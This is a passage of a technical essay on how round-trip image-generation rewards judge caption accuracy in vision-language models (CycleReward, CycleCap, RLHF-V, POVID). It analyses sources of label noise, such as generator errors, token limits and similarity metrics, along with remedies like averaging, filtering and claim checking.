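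The POVID labels involved no human judgement. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) took 17,000 answers from an existing training set, had GPT-4V insert mistakes into them, and used the originals as the preferred text. In one example, the original describes two men in a small boat with a television on board, and the altered version gives the men fishing poles.

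The original texts aren't always true either. Yu and colleagues note that language models wrote most training sets of this kind from text annotations, which introduces hallucinations. Both datasets also include answers to questions, and these answers often describe too little of the image for a generator to redraw it.

Even so, these labels suit the question better than ordinary preferences would, because people may prefer a caption for its style. They also make the raw score look weak. Suppose a method recognises the more accurate text in a share $d$ of pairs and guesses on the rest. Its agreement is then

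$$d + \frac{1-d}{2}.$$

The raw score's agreement of 58.6% and 61.2% is about what a method would achieve by recognising the better text in $d = 17\%$ and $d = 22\%$ of pairs, respectively, and guessing at random on the rest.

Matching GPT-4o is less impressive than it seems. On ImageRewardDB, where people had compared generated images, GPT-4o agreed with them only 24.8% of the time. Guessing between two images would agree about half the time, so a more likely explanation than poor judgment is that GPT-4o sometimes called a tie or gave no usable answer, which then counted as disagreement. If the same thing happened with the captions, the table understates how well GPT-4o judges them when it does choose.

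The 78.2% for the image-pair version of CycleReward also needs some caution, because it may partly reflect caption length. This version tends to prefer shorter captions, and inserting a mistake often makes a caption longer. The altered boat caption, for example, has 107 words, and the original has 89. An effect of length would help explain why the same model reached only 57.1% on RLHF-V.

Most of the raw score's misses probably come from the redrawing or the comparison, rather than from statements that no picture can show. Most of the mistakes that people corrected in RLHF-V concern visible things. Objects account for 41.2% of them, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes for 10.0% and actions for 5.3%. A generator could in principle draw nearly all of these.

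### True captions that lead to bad drawings

In one failure case from Bahng and colleagues, the caption "Broccoli soup" scored higher than "Two bowls of soup with broccoli and a spoon on a napkin" because the generator made an error when drawing the longer caption. A detailed caption gives the generator more to get wrong. Mentioning the spoon raises the score only if the generator draws it without making the rest of the picture worse.

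The loop that starts from text has the same problem. One generated image was faithful to its prompt for an abandoned building beside a river. But the return captioner, LLaVA-1.5, wrote that the scene had several people, and the image was ranked below another one.

Generators don't have to be wrong most of the time to cause many wrong labels. Suppose a photograph shows three cups, and a generator asked for any number of cups draws that number 60% of the time, one too few 20% of the time and one too many 20% of the time. The true caption "three cups" leads to three cups in 60% of drawings, and the false caption "two cups" does so in 20%. With one drawing from each caption, the possible outcomes are:

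- Only the true caption's drawing has three cups: $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$.
- Only the false caption's drawing has three cups: $0.4 \times 0.2 = 8\%$.
- Both drawings have three cups, or neither does: 44%.

In the last case, which caption wins depends on something else about the drawings. If that is equally likely to favor either caption, the true one wins 70% of the time overall and the false one 30%.

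Spatial relations can be even harder. On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether images follow their prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 11.49 out of 100 for spatial relations and 44.81 for object counts. CyclePrefDB and CycleCap used newer generators to redraw images, so these scores illustrate the problem but don't measure its current size.

The score can also penalize true statements that something is absent. If a caption correctly says that there are no people on the beach, a generator might respond to the word "people" by drawing some. The caption would then score lower than one that didn't mention people.

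### Text that the generator never reads

The 77-token limit causes a simpler error. A statement after the cut-off can't change the drawing, so the score is the same whether the statement is true or false.

The prompt length limit may have affected the agreement test. The average corrected answer in RLHF-V, counting punctuation, is about as long as the longest prompt Stable Diffusion 3 could accept, so many answers probably exceeded the limit. If an answer's only correction came past the cutoff, the generator would have received the same prompt for the original and corrected versions, and any difference in score would have come from its random starting noise.

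The same problem could be larger in CycleCap, where the trained 7-billion-parameter model's captions averaged 385 tokens on CompreCap. A generator limited to 77 tokens would process only the first fifth of a caption that long. Captions written during training may have been shorter, because the instructions were different. FLUX.1-dev, which accepts longer prompts, gave better results than Stable Diffusion 3 on all three captioning benchmarks, but that may be because it generates better images.

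### Which details the feedback improved

Results on the CAPability benchmark give indirect evidence about which details survive redrawing. Krestenitis and colleagues report separate scores for different kinds of detail. The scores shown here are for Qwen2-VL-7B before training and after training with each generator.

| Kind of detail | Before | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 73.52 | 74.17 | 77.57 |
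| Number of objects | 60.67 | 65.12 | 65.74 |
| Spatial relations | 69.11 | 71.29 | 71.08 |
| Visible text | 96.99 | 97.88 | 97.61 |
| Camera angle | 38.00 | 40.20 | 38.42 |
| Character identification | 54.83 | 58.73 | 62.67 |

Counting improved by 4 to 5 points with both generators, so their drawings were probably accurate enough for the model to learn something about numbers, despite individual mistakes. Spatial relations improved by about 2 points. Scores on visible text had little room to improve, so the small gain there doesn't show whether the generators can reproduce writing.

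The choice of generator also changed what the captioner learned. Training with FLUX.1-dev improved its naming of objects and characters much more than training with Stable Diffusion 3 did, while Stable Diffusion 3 improved its descriptions of the camera angle more. A captioner learns to report a detail better when the generator responds usefully to that detail.

### When the metric misjudges a good drawing

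The score can be wrong even when the generator follows the caption perfectly. Bahng and colleagues give the example of the text "a red bird is next to a blue berry" and two candidate photographs, one of a red bird and one of a blue bird. The generator correctly drew a red bird, but it placed the bird in the centre, as in many bird pictures, and the layout happened to resemble the photograph of the blue bird. The blue bird photograph scored 0.27 and the correct one 0.17.

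Because DreamSim emphasises the foreground, a false statement about the distant people in the beach photograph may also lower the score only slightly, even if the generator draws the error.

LPIPS has a more serious problem, because it compares images position by position. Suppose the rope in the beach photograph covers a share $a$ of the picture, and every position where the images differ adds the same amount to the error. If the caption leaves out the rope, the error is $a$. If the caption mentions the rope, the generator puts it in exactly the right place with probability $p$, and the error is zero. Otherwise the error is $2a$, because the rope is missing from one place and appears in another where it doesn't belong. The expected error from mentioning the rope is

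$$2a(1-p),$$

which is less than $a$ only if $p$ is greater than one half. Captions rarely specify a position that precisely, so a metric of this kind can punish a caption for mentioning something that is really there.

Both research teams tested the effect of changing the metric. The first result column in the next table shows CycleReward's accuracy on detailed captions after training on caption pairs. The other columns show Qwen2-VL-2B's scores after training with CycleCap.

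| Metric used for training | CycleReward, DetailCaps-4870 | CycleCap, CompreCap | CycleCap, CapsBench | CycleCap, MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No round-trip training | – | 59.35 | 69.70 | 3.63 |
| LPIPS | 53.16 | 59.70 | 64.05 | 3.49 |
| CLIP similarity | 57.90 | 60.58 | 71.16 | 3.94 |
| DreamSim | 58.02 | 62.09 | 72.11 | 3.71 |

When CycleCap used LPIPS as its similarity metric, training made the captioner worse on both CapsBench and MMHal-Bench. These results contradict Krestenitis and colleagues' claim that their method is robust to different similarity metrics. The 5.65-point fall on CapsBench fits the idea that LPIPS discourages detail. However, on CompreCap, the share of objects that the captions mentioned rose slightly, from 73.10 to 74.21, so the captioner didn't simply learn to leave objects out.

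DreamSim gave the best captions, but CLIP similarity gave the best hallucination score, so the metric that most encourages detail may not be the best for encouraging truth. The evidence is weak, since six or seven answers changing from "hallucinated" to "clean" could account for the 0.23 gap on MMHal-Bench. Yu and colleagues also found that the benchmark's written annotations were too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so they had people do it instead.

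Changing the generator had less effect than replacing DreamSim with LPIPS. CycleReward's accuracy on detailed captions was 58.02% with Stable Diffusion 3, 56.54% with FLUX.1-schnell and 56.42% with SDXL Turbo. CycleCap's scores with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-schnell differed by less than 0.1 on all three benchmarks.

The return captioner mattered more in the loop that starts from text. Replacing LLaVA-1.5-13B with InternVL2-26B raised CycleReward's accuracy on detailed captions from 51.74% to 57.21% but lowered its accuracy on generated images from 55.20% to 54.46%. Accuracy on detailed captions also depended on the text metric. It was 51.74% with Sentence-BERT and 47.27% with BERTScore, which compares texts word by word.

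### The same words in a different order

Winoground, a benchmark of 400 examples, tests whether a method can tell who is doing what to whom. Each example has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog". Generators and metrics may both struggle with these pairs because the two captions name the same objects.

In the first test, a method must choose the right caption for both images. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Bahng and colleagues found that the raw round-trip score succeeded 29.0% of the time, which is too close to 25% to rule out chance. The combined version of CycleReward reached 43.25%, and the larger version of VQAScore reached 58.5%.

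In the second test, the score must pick the right image for both captions. Random choices would again succeed 25% of the time, but the raw score succeeded only 17.5% of the time. A score can do worse than chance when one photograph looks more like both drawings than the other photograph does. The score then picks that photograph for both captions, so one of the two choices is wrong.

The first test is closer to training, where captions of the same image compete. This evidence suggests that if a captioner writes that the cat is chasing the dog when the dog is chasing the cat, the raw score will often fail to correct it.

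### Names, causes, moods and intentions

Some statements are hard to check by redrawing even with a perfect generator and metric. One example in CycleCap is a picture of a man in a red suit with his arms outstretched before a crowd. Before training, Qwen2-VL-7B described his expression as "intense and somewhat menacing" and mentioned a slight smile. After training, it left out the smile and added that he was "possibly a villain or a charismatic leader".

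Krestenitis and colleagues present the new caption as more detailed and accurate. Much of the added detail is visible, such as the man's long, wavy hair. But the caption also says he is possibly a villain or a leader, which depends on the story behind the picture. The word "possibly" weakens that claim without adding any evidence for it.

It is unclear whether training encouraged that phrase. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, "villain" is at least the 80th token of the caption, so a generator limited to 77 tokens would never receive it. With a longer limit, "villain" might lead the generator to draw a menacing face and dramatic lighting. If the photograph has those features, the phrase would raise the score even if the man were a hero.

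Other CycleCap captions contain similar additions. In one, a woman in a forest "appears to be in a contemplative or serious mood". Captions of the same photograph from the untrained model, RICO-Flash and the DPO-trained model don't mention her mood. The training instructions include describing people's expressions, which may encourage such remarks. These few published examples don't show how often CycleCap adds unsupported moods or whether the reward causes it to.

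The score can miss a false claim about a cause because different causes can produce the same visible result. A caption in CyclePrefDB says that it seems to have rained recently because the ground is wet. If a street-cleaning vehicle had wet the ground instead, a generator could draw the same street from either explanation, so the redrawing could confirm that the ground was wet but not how it got wet.

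The score can check a name only if the generator associates it with a particular appearance. A famous cartoon character's name can tell the generator which face, clothes and colours to draw, so a correct name raises the score and a wrong one should lower it. This may be why character identification improved so much with FLUX.1-dev. But if a caption calls an unknown woman Maria, the generator has no particular face to draw, so the score can't show whether the name is right. RICO-Flash's character identification score fell from 54.83 to 48.14, perhaps because GPT-4o replaced some names with descriptions when it rewrote the captions.

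Unsupported additions are most dangerous when they look plausible. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed that when a system such as CycleGAN converts one type of brain scan into another, it can add tumours if they are common in the target collection, or remove them if they are rare. The converted scan still looks like it belongs to that collection, but a doctor who relied on it could make the wrong diagnosis.

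### Averaging and filtering

Drawing several pictures from each caption is the most direct way to reduce the generator's random errors. A simple calculation shows how much it should help if randomness were the only problem. Suppose that, in every pair, the better caption's drawings score higher by $\delta$ on average, and that individual scores vary normally around their average with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $N$ drawings from each caption, the better caption wins with probability

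$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The raw score's accuracy on DetailCaps-4870 was 56.46% with one drawing. Under these assumptions, it should rise to about 64% with five drawings and 81% with thirty.

Actual accuracy levelled off below 60.5% after about five drawings. Errors that recur in every drawing probably explain part of the shortfall, and mistakes in the benchmark's labels may explain some of the rest.

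Bahng and colleagues also filtered their training data, dropping any pair of captions whose scores differed by less than 0.005 or whose preferred caption scored below 0.7. Without the filter, CycleReward's accuracy on detailed captions fell from 58.02% to 57.28%. The filter made a larger difference when CycleReward chose the best of many captions.

The filter removes labels that are probably noise, but it can't replace them with reliable ones. If two captions differ only in whether they call a man a villain, and the generator draws the same picture from both, the filter discards the pair and CycleReward learns nothing from it.

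### Learning a reward from many comparisons

Training a reward model helped more than filtering. On RLHF-V, agreement rose from 58.6% for the raw score to 66.5% for the combined CycleReward. By the earlier calculation, the share of pairs in which the method distinguishes the better text rises from 17% to 33%. On POVID, agreement rose only from 61.2% to 63.8%.

When Bahng and colleagues trained the network to predict the round-trip score itself instead of which caption scored higher, its accuracy on detailed captions dropped to 41.87%, worse than guessing. They suggest that learning to rank captions captures relative quality better than learning to reproduce exact scores.

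A test of how CycleReward responds to hallucinations used 14,143 image-caption pairs in which annotators had marked the false parts. All versions of CycleReward tended to give lower rewards to captions with a larger share of false parts, but this tendency was strongest in VQAScore. The versions trained on caption pairs also tended to give longer captions higher rewards, which can encourage useful detail but can also favour captions with more unsupported statements.

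### Checking the statements themselves

Another remedy is to correct the text directly. Yu and colleagues trained a model on about 1,400 human-corrected answers with a version of DPO that gives extra weight to the corrected words. Where ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in an answer, their method uses

$$\log\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u}\log p(y_i|x,y_{<i}) + \gamma\sum_{y_i \in y_c}\log p(y_i|x,y_{<i})\right].$$

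Here $y_u$ contains the unchanged words, $y_c$ contains the corrected ones, and $\gamma$ is greater than 1. The factor $N = |y_u| + \gamma|y_c|$ keeps long answers from gaining an advantage. With 60 unchanged words, 5 corrected ones and $\gamma = 5$, the corrected words get 29% of the total weight instead of 8%. Like the word penalties in ESREAL, this focuses training on the words that were wrong.

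Human evaluators found at least one hallucination in 74.7% of the starting model's answers and in 55.5% of the final model's. The share of answers with position errors fell from 16.4% to 7.5%, and the share with number errors fell from 26.0% to 14.4%. These are two of the areas where generators can give misleading feedback. The score for detailed description also fell, from 79.7 to 75.3. Round-trip training, by contrast, has tended to improve detail more than truthfulness.

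The corrections account for only part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on a human-labelled question-answering dataset and stopped cropping training images, since cropping can remove objects that the text mentions. They report that each change reduced hallucinations.

Automatic checks can catch some errors without new human labels. ESREAL had 78% success at spotting inserted errors, compared with 61.2% for the raw score on POVID, though the two tests used different captions and errors. ESREAL still depends on what the image generator draws.

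Shi and colleagues' FactCycle test avoids that limitation by having AI judges check each claim against the original photograph, although the judges can also make mistakes. The test excludes claims that a picture can't settle, such as "possibly a villain". To discourage such claims, developers would have to count them as unsupported.
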